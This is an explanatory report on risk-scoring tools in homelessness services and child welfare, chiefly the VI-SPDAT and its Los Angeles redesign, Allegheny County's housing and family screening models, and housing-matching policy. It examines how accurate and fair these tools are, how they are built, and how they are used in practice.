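The team linked these records to 71,747 VI-SPDAT assessments from 2015 to 2018. It then had to account for the effect of housing, a problem that also complicates the studies of returns to homelessness. Black adults had received permanent housing at higher rates, so ignoring its effect could have made them seem at lower risk than they were. For each housed person, the researchers used the records of similar people in the same area who had not been housed to estimate what would have happened without housing. The main results barely changed when they instead assumed that housing had no effect or a much larger one.

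A statistical model then weighted each question by how well the answer predicted harm. The team measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later came to harm than to one who did not. The VI-SPDAT's AUC was 0.54, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

The team measured fairness by taking everyone who did come to harm and calculating how far the tool's predicted risk fell short of 100%. If a tool gave such a person a 40% chance of harm, the shortfall was 60%. A group's average shortfall is its generalised false negative rate. The table shows this rate for the VI-SPDAT, for a version of the form weighted only for accuracy, and for the version the team finally proposed.

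| | VI-SPDAT | Weighted for accuracy only | Proposed tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Risk missed, white adults | 54% | 55% | 61% |
| Risk missed, Black adults | 60% | 58% | 61% |
| Risk missed, Latino adults | 57% | 55% | 61% |
| Gap between Black and white adults, in points | 5.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Among people who went on to suffer harm, the VI-SPDAT gave Black adults lower scores than white adults, which is better evidence of bias than a gap in average scores. It missed the most risk among Black men, at 61%, compared with 58% for Black women and 54% for white men. But this measure of missed risk is flawed because it counts only what the county recorded. If the sheriff books Black people for conduct that would not lead to a white person's arrest, some Black adults will count as harmed although they were no more ill or endangered than white adults who were not arrested,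 and the tool will appear to have missed them.

### How the proposed tool closes the gap

Weighting the questions for accuracy reduced the gap between Black and white adults by more than half, but it created a new one for people aged 60 and over. To remove the remaining gaps, the team changed the model's training data. It relabelled the lowest-risk people in the favoured group who had come to harm as unharmed, and the highest-risk people in the other group who had not come to harm as harmed. It then retrained the model repeatedly, varying the number of relabelled records, until every gap was under one point and the AUC was still above 0.60.

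The gap closed mainly because the tool now misses more of the risk among white adults. The share it misses among Black adults hardly changed, and is higher than under the version weighted for accuracy alone. Black adults still move up the queue, because staff use the score to rank people against each other. But they do so by displacing white adults who will also come to harm, not because the tool has become better at recognising Black adults in danger. A community might reasonably prefer the more accurate version, with its gap of 2.2 points.

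In 2021, the consultancy Focus Strategies found that the assessment used in Alameda County, across the bay from San Francisco, gave lower scores mainly to Black households (Focus Strategies, 2025). Changes that would have narrowed that gap risked opening one for Latino households. The consultants then looked at whether accounting for where people lived could help.

In Los Angeles, the proposed tool is a small overall improvement on the VI-SPDAT. Of the tenth of people it scores highest, 57% came to harm, compared with 49% of the top tenth under the VI-SPDAT. With either tool, most people in danger will still not have scores that stand out from the rest.

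### New wording, new weights

The model needed only nine of the VI-SPDAT's questions. The community groups thought nine could not give a credible picture of someone's life, so the team restored others, for a total of 19. Most are worth one point. The main exception is whether the police have detained the person for more than 24 hours in the past six months. The model gave that question 14 points, and the researchers cut it to five so that it would not dominate the score.

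A recent detention is a good predictor partly because sheriff's bookings are among the harms the tool tries to predict. If police detain Black people more readily, the same unequal treatment that harms them elsewhere moves them up the housing list. That may be a fair outcome, but the score is then partly a measure of policing. The new form also drops the direct questions about mental illness, head injury and learning disability, so a person whose psychosis has never put them in contact with a hospital, a crisis line or a jail could score lower than before.

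The advisory board rewrote most of the questions that remained. The VI-SPDAT asks whether drinking or drug use has ever got someone kicked out of a home or a programme. The new version asks whether the person believes that drinking or drugs have made it harder to find or keep housing. Several questions now come with an assurance that the client won't be punished for answering "yes". Under the report's guidance, case managers should also wait until after the first meeting to use the form, find a private place, ask whether the client would prefer another interviewer, and offer breaks after painful questions.

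These changes respond to concerns workers had raised. In a 2020 survey of 45 service providers, more than two-thirds called the sensitivity of the questions a serious obstacle, and 52% named clients' lack of trust. Only 6% thought the VI-SPDAT worked very well for Black clients, and only 13% thought so for white clients.

In a pilot, 18 case managers tried the new form with 49 clients, who were paid $60 to take part. Of the clients, 98% were comfortable with the process, and several case managers said they learned new things about people they already knew well. But the team did not keep the clients' answers, so it could not check whether the new wording leads clients to report more illness, whether it does so equally across racial groups, or whether the answers predict harm. The weights come from answers to the old questions, and the researchers expect the new questions to produce higher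 scores for people in the same circumstances.

Waiting to assess people until they trust a case manager also creates a disparity, because those who see the same case manager every week will be assessed under good conditions, while those who avoid services or move around may wait a long time.

### Where the fairness holds

The researchers recommend giving priority for permanent supportive housing to people who score 17 or more out of 24. About 5% of the people in their data would have qualified, whereas more than 60% had a VI-SPDAT score in the supportive housing band. But 12% of the people assessed received supportive housing within two years, so staff would have to go well below 17 to fill the same number of homes, and the racial gaps in who gets missed start to grow again below that score. The researchers say that a score below 17 should not rule anyone out for housing, and that staff should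 use other information to match people to homes.

Los Angeles staff evidently did not follow VI-SPDAT scores strictly. Black adults accounted for 51% of the people who moved into supportive housing there between 2016 and 2018, a larger share than under any of the VI-SPDAT cut-offs tested. Under the proposed tool with a cut-off of 17, the share would be 45%. A county that strictly followed the fairer score would therefore have housed proportionally fewer Black adults than its staff did with the biased one. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority likewise told The Markup that the VI-SPDAT's racial effects did not show up in housing placements. But a Black applicant with an understated score may still have lost a home to someone in less danger.

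The status of the revised form in 2026 is unclear. The 2023 report left the decision to the authorities and included no plan for introducing the form. At the time, the Authority intended to drop the VI-SPDAT but was still using it for supportive housing. The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024) described the change as under way that February.

### Allegheny County replaces the questions with records

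Allegheny County went further and removed most of the interview. Since 2020 its homeless services have used the Allegheny Housing Assessment, a predictive risk model that draws on the same kind of county records as the model at its child welfare hotline. The model estimates a person's chances of three events within a year if they stay homeless: an inpatient stay for mental illness, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits. Staff see a score from 1 to 10.

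This addresses two of the VI-SPDAT's weaknesses. People no longer have to tell a stranger about an addiction for it to be counted, and two workers who look up the same person on the same day get the same result.

As a benchmark, the Los Angeles researchers built a model from about 100 pieces of information, including each person's past use of county health, mental health, welfare and justice services. Its AUC was 0.83, compared with the 0.64 they could get from the questionnaire alone. It missed 42% of the risk among people who came to harm, while every version of the questionnaire missed more than half. These Los Angeles figures don't establish how accurate Allegheny's model is, but they explain why a county with good data would want to use it.

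Part of that advantage may be circular, because the harms used to test the model also come from records. For example, two men might have the same untreated psychosis, but one is admitted to a public hospital every winter while the other hides from outreach workers and has not seen a doctor in ten years. A model built on records will rank the first man higher. When only his next admission appears in the data, the model will look accurate, even if the second man spent the winter in greater danger.

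A person may lack records because they are new to the county, get care elsewhere, or fear hospitals and police. When Allegheny County has too little data about someone, it scores them with an alternative assessment based on questions, so two people in the same queue may have been measured in different ways. The alternative does not help someone whose file has enough entries for the model to run but omits the illness that matters most, which they could have chosen to report on a questionnaire.

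The choice of events also matters for race. A jail booking depends on policing as well as on what a person does, so heavier policing of Black residents would tend to raise their scores. Poorer access to psychiatric care would lower them, because a person who cannot get a hospital bed has no inpatient stay on record. The two effects could roughly cancel out across the group and still leave many people in it misranked.

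### Prevention programmes in the Bay Area

Scoring has since spread to people who still have a home. In six parts of the San Francisco Bay Area, tenants who fear losing their housing can apply online for financial help, and a risk screener identifies those most likely to become homeless. *Serving Highest Needs* (Klingmann and Gross, 2026) analyzes about 55,000 applications made between May 2021 and July 2025. Klingmann and Gross work at the California Policy Lab, a University of California research institute that also contributed to the Los Angeles redesign.

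Here, by contrast, Black applicants were more likely than others to get priority, as were people aged 18 to 24 and households with children. Applicants could qualify by scoring above a threshold or by having been homeless in the past two years. Both routes rely on circumstances that people have less reason to hide than drug use, but the second also reflects past inequality. Black residents are more likely to have been homeless, so counting recent homelessness will tend to favour them.

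That may be what a prevention programme should do. But these are raw differences in who gets priority, and they do not show whether the screener identifies the people who would otherwise have lost their homes. Klingmann and Gross note that, in other prevention programmes, many applicants who seemed at high risk stayed housed without any help. The screener also gave priority to 61% of applications, so most of the choice about whom to help is made after scoring.

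## From a housing score to a housing offer

In Los Angeles, too, much of the decision about who gets housing comes after scoring. About 75,000 people were homeless there in January 2024, and the system had 22,266 units of permanent housing, most of them occupied. For *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues interviewed 13 policymakers who influence how the region shares out those homes. Four had worked as caseworkers or as matchers, the staff who pair people with vacancies, and two had been homeless.

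The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) used to rank people by VI-SPDAT score, so someone with 14 points came ahead of someone with 13. After evidence of racial bias and poor accuracy, LAHSA stopped using the score to set people's place in the queue. It now uses the score only to help decide whether a person is eligible for permanent supportive housing. This suits a tool with a margin of error of several points, but LAHSA needs another way to choose among the many people who qualify.

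### From the list to a name

A caseworker enters the person's answers and score in a shared database, the Homeless Management Information System. LAHSA runs separate systems for adults, families and young people across eight areas of the county. When a unit becomes vacant, a matcher looks for someone to house there. Each area had a few matchers of its own until July 2024, when LAHSA took over matching for permanent supportive housing.

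The matcher must first follow the funder's rules. Some units are only for veterans or people with HIV, and others require a certain age, a mental health condition or a long spell of homelessness. Several interviewees said that undocumented immigrants cannot get permanent supportive housing. The person with the highest score in the county may therefore be ineligible for the only vacant unit, which could go to someone with a much lower score. Matches also depend on location, because some areas build no housing and their staff have to "beg" other areas for units.

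Among clients who fit a vacancy, much depends on what the caseworker can add. Many communities hold case conferences, where staff from several agencies discuss who should get which vacancy. Caseworkers can supply details that the database leaves out. One interviewee compared a man with a prosthetic leg and asthma to a man with schizophrenia and chronic lung disease. Both have a disability and a chronic illness on file, but they need very different amounts of support, and a caseworker who knows this can say so. But a client's chances then depend on having a caseworker who knows them well and answers messages, and caseworkers change often. Two interviewees said that some clients are lucky to get a better caseworker.

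Two also said that politicians intervene in individual cases. When a politician calls about a client, one said, "we have to do it", whatever the score. In the data, such an override would look like any other placement of a low-scoring client.

### Raising, repeating and recording the score

Workers can also change the score. Three of the policymakers thought that scores in Los Angeles were inflated, because clients know that a high score leads to housing and caseworkers want their clients housed. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* summarises research by Karusala and colleagues (2019), who found that workers sometimes reassessed a client when the score differed from their own view of the person's vulnerability. The workers then used the new score to justify a housing match they already had in mind.

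A second interview can correct a mistake, as it may have done for Chantel Jones in Los Angeles, or it can move a favoured client ahead of others in equal need. The database does not show which has happened. Charlotte's review committee allows such corrections to be made openly.

Toronto uses its own assessment instead of the VI-SPDAT. For *The Datafication of Care*, researchers spent three months with the city's homelessness services, interviewed 31 staff and watched 21 at work for about 60 hours. Shelter workers sort new arrivals into low, medium and high needs, based on the person's answers and what the workers see themselves, and update the form as they learn more. But the city trains workers to write down what clients tell them, even when the workers doubt it.

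One client arrived at a shelter straight from hospital, weak and struggling on the stairs, and said they had no medical issues. The worker recorded no medical issues so that the client could go and lie down, and left the subject for a housing worker to raise once the client trusted them more. That was probably kind, but it meant the database held an answer the worker had good reason to doubt.

Asking people the same questions repeatedly makes their answers less reliable. Toronto's shelters rarely have a bed for someone on their first call, and if the person calls again a day later, the call centre has to repeat its main questions. Shelters ask them again too, because they cannot see each other's notes. One worker described a frustrated white client who, when asked his race, said he was black. Such answers can affect who gets help, because some groups have priority on waiting lists for housing.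 Supervisors recruited some of the study's participants, who may therefore have been more conscientious than other workers, but that would make the problems it found more worrying.

Researchers have less often asked homeless people about these tools. Kuo and colleagues (2023) did so in workshops built around comic strips, described in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services*. The workshops covered a tool already in use that, like Allegheny County's, ranks people using government records. According to *The Datafication of Care*, this and related studies raised concerns that such tools may not be valid and may favour easily counted facts over the circumstances behind them.

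### Refusals and empty flats

A client who has been matched with housing may still need a Social Security card or other papers before moving in, and can also decline the offer. Some offers suit people badly. One Los Angeles policymaker said that a shared shelter can remind people of jail if they have spent a long time there.

Providers can also turn people away, for example when someone does not meet the funder's criteria. It is hard to tell from interviews how often they do so for other reasons, but a Toronto shelter supervisor thought the risk was real. The supervisor supported the rule that keeps shelters from seeing each other's notes, because staff who had read a person's file might decide "we're not going to bring that person here".

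Sometimes staff cannot find the person. KCRW's *Karen Bass introduces new system for homeless housing* quotes an aide to Mayor Karen Bass as saying that Los Angeles had kept apartments open for two to four months while staff looked for one person at a time. The Los Angeles Mayor's Office called the system "dysfunctional, impractical and inequitable" when the council voted to reform it. The mayor was campaigning for that reform, but such delays are a predictable result of ranking strictly by vulnerability, since the people in most danger are often the hardest to reach.

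Most clients wait without knowing their place in the queue. Staff deliberately withhold some information to protect clients, manage their expectations or stop them gaming the system. One policymaker feared that people would give up on the government if they knew that a home would take ten years. Another saw dangers in telling them, but admitted that if she were homeless, she would want to know. Clients who do not know their place in the queue also cannot tell when staff have passed them over.

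### Who will control placements in Los Angeles

LAHSA is losing its role. On October 26, 2026, the members of the Los Angeles Continuum of Care voted to put the county in charge of the database and coordinated entry, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead* (2026). The city had wanted those roles and had considered legal action, but supported the vote after reaching an agreement with the county the week before.

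Under that tentative agreement, the city would place people in the permanent supportive housing it funds, but the binding text had not yet been written. Newsroom America's *L.A. to Gain Control Over Who Gets Housed in City-Funded Units* (2026), which republishes the mayor's announcement, says that the system currently offers 91% of the city's units for homeless people to households from across the county, with no preference for those in the city. City officials argue that the city builds most of the housing and has most of the region's homeless people. Hall's *LAHSA Settles Federal Suspension Lawsuit with HUD* (2026) reports that a court settlement approved on November 16 gives LAHSA until the end of 2027 to hand coordinated entry to the county.

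If the final agreement favours city residents, where a person sleeps could matter more than how ill they are. A flat in Los Angeles could go to someone sleeping in the city instead of a sicker person in a tent a few streets away in Santa Monica.

### Ten homes and a hundred applicants

In the Los Angeles redesign, the rate of harm among the top-scoring tenth was 49% for the VI-SPDAT and 57% for the proposed tool, which gives a rough idea of how much a better ranking helps. In a hypothetical month, 10 homes fall vacant and 100 people are eligible, 40 of whom (an invented number) will come to harm if they stay homeless.

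| How staff fill the 10 homes | Homes that go to people in danger | People in danger left out |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 4 | 36 |
| Highest VI-SPDAT scores | about 5 | about 35 |
| Highest scores on the proposed tool | about 6 | about 34 |
| Perfect foresight | 10 | 30 |

The better questionnaire gets roughly one more person in danger into a home, which is worth having and costs little. But in every row 90 people still don't get a home, and even perfect prediction would leave 30 of the 40 people in danger without one. Adding two homes and filling them using the old score would reach about as many people in danger as the new tool does, and would house 12 people instead of 10.

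The gain also shrinks if the score does not decide every placement. If funders' rules, lost contact and calls from politicians decide four of the ten placements, and those four homes reach people in danger no more often than a lottery would, the new tool's advantage falls from about 0.8 of a person to 0.5. Caseworkers who know their clients well might choose better than either tool, but the interviews can't show whether they do, because nobody followed up the people whom workers moved up or passed over.

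### Why scarcity widens the gap between groups

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, argue that ranking can produce large inequalities between groups even if nobody discriminates. In their model, an agency sorts people into ranked categories and serves the top category first. When homes run out partway through a category, everyone in it has the same chance:

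chance of a home = homes left for the category ÷ people in the category

Everyone in a higher category gets a home, and nobody in a lower one does.

In the example, 20 of the 100 applicants might be in the top category. Group A has 40 members and group B has 60, with 10 from each in the top category. With 10 homes, each person in the top category has a one-in-two chance. Five of A's 40 members get a home (12.5%) and five of B's 60 do (8.3%), so A's members are 50% more likely to get one. With 50 homes, everyone in the top category is housed and 30 homes remain for the other 80 people, so 53% of A and 48% of B get a home. The gap grows from 4.2 to 5.2 percentage points, but A's members are now only 11% more likely to get a home. Agencies rank people because homes are scarce, and scarcity also makes one group's relative advantage from ranking larger.

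Moon and Guha work through an example using shelter counts from a large North American city in October 2024. In their example, families get priority over single adults, which favours refugee claimants. With homes for 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of non-refugees would get one. An official sees a gap of about one percentage point, while a non-refugee sees that refugees have a 26% better chance.

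As an alternative, the paper examines setting aside a fixed share of homes for each category. Giving 70% to families and 30% to single adults cuts the refugees' advantage to 13%. In the ten-home example, the same split between the top category and everyone else would cut A's advantage from 50% to 29%, but three homes would go to people with a lower priority.

The shelter example demonstrates the arithmetic and does not test a score that any agency uses. The gap between refugees and others follows directly from putting families first, so whether it is unfair depends on whether families need housing more urgently. Ratios can also make small changes look dramatic. If one group has a 40% chance and another 1%, adding one percentage point to each cuts the ratio from 40 to about 20, although the gap is still 39 points. Moon and Guha do not reject ranking, and they accept that a lottery may be hard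 to defend when some people's needs are far more acute. But their argument means that group gaps would remain even if a questionnaire had no bias, as long as a larger share of one group is in the top category.

### Greatest need or greatest benefit

Ranking by vulnerability puts the people in most danger first. An agency could instead rank people by how much a home would help them:

need = chance of harm without a home
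benefit = chance of harm without a home − chance of harm with one

For instance, a woman with a severe illness might have a 90% chance of serious harm on the street and a 70% chance in supportive housing, while a man's chance might fall from 60% to 10% once he is housed. She has the greater need, but housing would reduce his risk by 50 percentage points and hers by 20. Ten homes for people like her would prevent two cases of serious harm, and ten for people like him would prevent five.

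The argument for prioritizing people by benefit is that it prevents more harm with the same homes. But it can leave the sickest people outside because they are hard to help, sometimes only because the services are poor. A building with a nurse on site might lower the woman's risk far below 70%. Benefit is also harder to estimate than need, because it requires estimating a person's risk both with and without housing, while need requires only the risk without it.

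Giving supportive housing to the people with the highest scores can also mean giving it to those who benefit most. In the data from Petry and colleagues, the gap in returns to homelessness between rapid rehousing and permanent supportive housing was about twice as wide at a score of 10 as at 8. This suggests that higher scorers gained more from supportive housing, but staff chose the placements, so the gap may partly reflect whom they chose.

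Johnston and colleagues describe tools that researchers have designed around several of these goals. Toros and Flaming (2018) gave priority to people likely to cost public services the most, and argued that the savings could pay for help for others. Kube, Das and Fowler (2019) allocated help to reduce the number of families who become homeless again. Tang and colleagues (2023) used Los Angeles records to estimate which kind of help would get each client out of homelessness. Their model sends each new client to one of three first-come, first-served queues, for permanent supportive housing, rapid rehousing or services alone.

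Tang's model would help 2% more clients, or about 300 people, leave homelessness than Los Angeles's actual matches did. That estimate assumes that staff follow every recommendation and that the database contains everything that influenced past matches. The second assumption is doubtful when caseworkers know things that the database omits.

Johnston and colleagues showed the 13 policymakers two versions of the model. One gave racial groups equal rates of permanent supportive housing, and the other gave them equal rates of leaving homelessness. Earlier research had found that a system can rarely achieve both. The policymakers disagreed about which was fairer. One felt better about equal access to housing, because a model that learned from past outcomes might underserve Latino and Asian clients whom the system had rarely helped before. Another pointed out that not everyone needs permanent supportive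 housing.

By the end, five were positive about using AI for matching, seven had mixed views and one was opposed. This is weak evidence of support, since two of the study's co-authors had helped design the model and an AI specialist conducted the interviews. Nearly all the policymakers wanted people to stay involved in the decision. One doubted this would be enough, because rushed case managers who think they lack the full history may treat the tool's suggestion as a rule.

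Los Angeles also has little data on who benefits from a home. One policymaker said that once staff have placed a client, they mark the case "Check! Housed." and seldom record whether the placement was any good.

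## How a child welfare risk model is built and what it predicts

Los Angeles seldom records what happened to the people it housed. Child welfare agencies keep much fuller records because they log every referral, investigation and court order. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) uses these records to estimate the chance that a judge will order a child's removal within two years if the hotline sends the referral for investigation.

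The score affects only the calls that screeners have discretion over. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate any report of abuse or severe neglect, and these made up 17% of reports in 2015. The rest are mostly about less severe neglect. Screeners screened in 48% of them between April 2010 and May 2016, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

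### The records behind a score

The screener enters everyone connected with the call: the alleged victim, other children, parents, the alleged perpetrator and other adults at the address. Software looks each person up in a data warehouse that links 21 sources, including child welfare files, jail bookings, and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. The software detects some, but not all, of the people who appear under two identity numbers, so part of a person's history may not count.

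The software calculates variables for each child, grouped by the role each person plays in the referral. A father whom the caller accuses is both "parent" and "perpetrator", so his months in the county jail can enter the calculation twice. Other variables count the child's referrals in the past 90 days, or record whether the call came in the morning or whether Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the methodology for the second version, lists all the variables.

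Gaps in the records also affect the score. A parent who spent a year in another county's jail has the same values on the jail variables as one who was never jailed. If the warehouse holds only basic details such as age and address for everyone on the call, the tool gives no score. This happened with about 10% of referrals in April 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

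The county left race out because including it did not make the score more accurate. It acknowledges that other variables, such as criminal justice history, are correlated with race. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 ACLU audit by Gerchick and colleagues based on the county's own data, reports that 65% of referred households with a Black member had someone with a county jail record, compared with 40% of other households. No family gets points for race directly, but scores can still differ by race.

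### From records to a probability

To build version 2, the developers took 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child on one referral. They kept the 45,801 in which screeners had sent the referral for investigation, and used 32,224 of these to fit the model and 13,577 to test it. They had 451 candidate variables.

The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each variable x by a weight β, adds up the results, and converts the total z into a probability p between 0 and 1:

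z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₄₅₁x₄₅₁

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose, with invented weights, that the starting value β₀ is −3, which alone gives a 5% chance of removal. A referral in the past 90 days adds 0.8 and being under a year old adds 0.5, so a child with both has a total of −1.7, or a 15% chance. If a parent's time in jail in the past year adds another 0.6, the total is −1.1 and the chance rises to 25%.

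With 451 variables, an ordinary regression picks up coincidences in the training data that do not recur. The developers therefore used a method called LASSO, which chooses the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ Σ |βⱼ|

Here y is 1 if the court removed the child and 0 otherwise. The first part measures how badly the predictions fit the n children in the training data. The second part penalizes the size of the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A variable that does not improve the fit enough to offset its penalty gets a weight of exactly zero. In version 2, 126 variables had nonzero weights.

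The developers compared methods by AUC, the measure the Los Angeles researchers used for their questionnaires. Suppose a court removes two children, who scored 18 and 9, and leaves three at home, who scored 15, 8 and 3. There are six ways to pair a removed child with one who stayed. The AUC is the share of those pairs in which the removed child has the higher score, here 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. AUC measures only ranking, so it would not change if the model doubled every child's predicted chance.

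On the test records, ordinary regression had an AUC of 0.64 and LASSO 0.76. Two methods that combine hundreds of decision trees did no better than LASSO. The developers chose LASSO partly because its list of weights is much easier to check and repair.

### What changed between versions

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | August 2016 to November 2018 | From December 2018 | By 2023 |
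| Event predicted | Removal if screened in; another referral if screened out | Removal | Removal |
| Main changes in the data | Included public benefits and mental health diagnoses | Dropped benefits and most mental health variables; added birth records and the current allegation | Included mental health diagnoses again |

Version 1 of the model scored each child's risk of removal to foster care and risk of another referral, then showed the screener the highest score among all the children. If one child scored 12 for removal and 15 for another referral, and a sibling scored 7 and 11, the screener saw 15. The screener could not tell from that number which of the two risks it measured.

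The county dropped the re-referral score for several reasons. A high score could come from a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling the hotline. Referral is also the step at which Black children are most overrepresented, so a model that predicts referrals tends to give them higher scores. Screeners thought many of the high-scoring calls did not need investigating. The re-referral score also added nothing to the removal score when the developers compared both with hospital injuries.

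The data changed because the county's systems had started recording mental health diagnoses and benefits differently, so the live data no longer matched the records used to set the weights. Some variables also relied on information from finished files, but at the time of a call it was still in temporary ones. The county added the current allegation because screeners asked for it. It had originally left the allegation out so that screeners could weigh it themselves alongside the long-term risk.

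### What a score of 20 means

The developers sorted the predicted chances for individual children into 20 equal groups and numbered them. A child who scores 20 has a predicted chance in the top 5% of the reference data. The score is a rank, so a child who scores 20 is not necessarily twice as likely to be removed as one who scores 10.

A similar model in a Colorado county shows the chances behind the ranks. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together*, describe a tool trained on about 500,000 child records, with an AUC of 0.76. Its screen showed the predicted chance of removal within two years next to the score. For 1,000 children at each of three scores, the predictions work out as follows:

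| Score | Predicted chance of removal | Children removed | Children not removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.5% | Fewer than 5 | More than 995 |
| 15 | 14% | 140 | 860 |
| 20 | 48% | 480 | 520 |

Six out of seven children who score 15 out of 20 would not be removed from home, though someone who sees that score might assume the child is in serious danger. Even at the top score, more than half would stay at home. Some of those 520 families may still need help, so investigating them is not necessarily a mistake. The workers had the percentages on screen but seem to have discussed only the score.

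The percentages may also be out of date, because they come from records for 2010 to 2014. During the 17-month trial of the tool, which began in November 2020, the agency removed 2% of the children. If one child in 20 had scored 20 and the agency had removed 48% of them, those removals alone would have amounted to 2.4% of all the children. The follow-up was shorter than two years, so the 2% and 2.4% figures do not necessarily conflict.

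In Allegheny County, courts removed about 55% of the children in the test data who scored 20. The county treats a referral as high-risk, and investigates it by default, if any child scores 18 or more and at least one child is below an age limit. Of every 100 investigated referrals in the test data, version 2 of the model would have flagged about 24, and a court removed a child in about 11 of those. A court also removed a child in about 10 of the 76 referrals that the model would not have flagged.

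Published estimates of the tool's ranking ability vary. The county first reported an AUC of about 0.77 for version 1. It later lowered this to 0.70 because the developers had put some siblings in the training data and others in the test data, which made the test too easy. The developers report 0.76 for version 2, with 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for others. Grimon and Mills cite an internal county figure of 0.72. All are well above chance, but the tool still makes many errors in individual cases.

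### Whether high scorers get hurt

A model can predict removals well without predicting harm. To test for harm, the developers linked referrals to records from the Pittsburgh children's hospital that treats most of the county's children. Under version 1, 0.65% of children with a removal score of 20 went to hospital for self-inflicted injury or attempted suicide, compared with 0.03% of those with a score of 1. The rate was about 21 times higher in the top group, but more than 99% of children in that group had no such visit. The developers also published a hospital comparison in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2020, listed in the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

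For version 2, they compared children on high-risk referrals with all other referred children. The table gives odds ratios for a hospital visit after the referral, where 1 means no difference between the groups. Cancer is a control because maltreatment does not cause it, so a sound score should not predict it.

| Reason for the visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
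| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The score predicted injuries, though less strongly for Black children. Its link with cancer was weak overall, so the developers concluded that it identifies only abuse-related risk. But among children who were not Black, high-risk referrals predicted cancer about as well as injury from abuse, and the cancer result was statistically significant. Cancer in children is rare and the estimate is imprecise, but part of the link with injuries may still come from something else, such as how often different families use that hospital.

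The developers also looked at deaths and near-deaths more than 50 days after a referral. Each extra point on the score was associated with 0.074 more of these per 1,000 children, or about 1.4 more per 1,000 between the lowest score and the highest. The score is useful for finding a group at higher risk, but it cannot predict which child will die. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills checked the score against hospital records that its developers did not have, and children with higher scores again had more of the hospital visits associated with maltreatment.

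### Better than what?

The county justifies the tool by comparing its scores with screeners' earlier decisions. Screeners had screened out one in four of the children the model put in its highest-risk group. They had also screened in 48% of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1% of those ended in removal. This comparison favours the model because it evaluates screeners by the event the model predicts, but a 1% removal rate suggests that many families were investigated for little reason.

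In California, researchers compared a similar model with the Structured Decision Making checklist that the state already used to assess families' risk. Among the 7% of children that each tool rated riskiest, 74.9% of the model's group went into foster care, compared with 50.3% of the checklist's (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Investigators confirmed later allegations for 33.0% of the model's group and 12.8% of the checklist's. The research team included two of the AFST's developers.

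Before the launch, the county also commissioned an ethical analysis from two academics, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill. They accepted that any system will wrongly stigmatise some families, and argued that the tool should be judged by whether it does so less than the existing process. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, they found the tool ethically appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches.

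The county calls this analysis independent, but Dare and Gambrill were members of the consortium that won the contract to develop the tool. They also wrote before the county revised the accuracy figures downwards. Their comparative argument still holds, since the revised figure of 0.70 is much better than chance. But it depends on judging accuracy by how well the tool predicts removal, a standard that critics dispute.

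### When the agency's own action is the target

The model uses removal as a proxy for danger to the child. The county's current web page says the score estimates the likelihood of "harm within two years", but the model predicts a court order for removal, and the agency starts the process that leads to that order.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 children in equal danger. Investigators in the first are quicker to go to court, and judges there remove 20 children, compared with 10 in the second. If some variable distinguished the neighbourhoods, a model trained on these records would predict twice the risk for children in the first. The difference would reflect how investigators behave, and agencies using the scores would then send more investigators there.

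The county replies that removal is "reasonably independent" of the agency because a judge makes the decision and parents, children and the county all have lawyers. This is only partly convincing, because judges rule only on cases the agency brings. A better reply is that investigators never see the score, so it cannot sway them directly, and that children with high scores do have more injuries. The hospital data make it unlikely that the model predicts only agency habits, but they cannot show how much of a given score comes from those habits.

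Removal is also too narrow a target. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that agencies can often make a child safer without separating the family. If drug treatment for a mother solves the problem, the records show no removal, and the model treats her child as not at risk. Screeners who followed the score too closely would neglect the families for whom help works best.

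Alternatives to predicting removal from the home are also flawed. Re-referrals depend on who calls the hotline, and deaths are too rare to train a model on. The developers of the Colorado tool chose removal because it was one of the more reliable signs of serious concern in the agency's records.

### The families nobody investigated

The county knows what happened after an investigation only for families it investigated. Version 2 was trained on 45,801 of the 82,211 records, and its reported accuracy was also measured on investigated children. But screeners use it on every referral they have discretion over, including many of the kind they used to close.

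This could distort the scores if screeners knew things that were not in the database. Suppose 100 families have identical files. Screeners hear something alarming in 40 of the calls and investigate those, and courts remove children from 12 of the 40 families, or 30%. Had screeners investigated the other 60, courts would have removed children from only 3 more families, for an overall rate of 15%. The model is trained only on the 40 investigated families, so it gives all 100 a 30% chance of removal.

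The hospital comparison is somewhat reassuring because it covers all 82,211 records, including families whom screeners turned away. It cannot show how many of those families' children a court would have removed.

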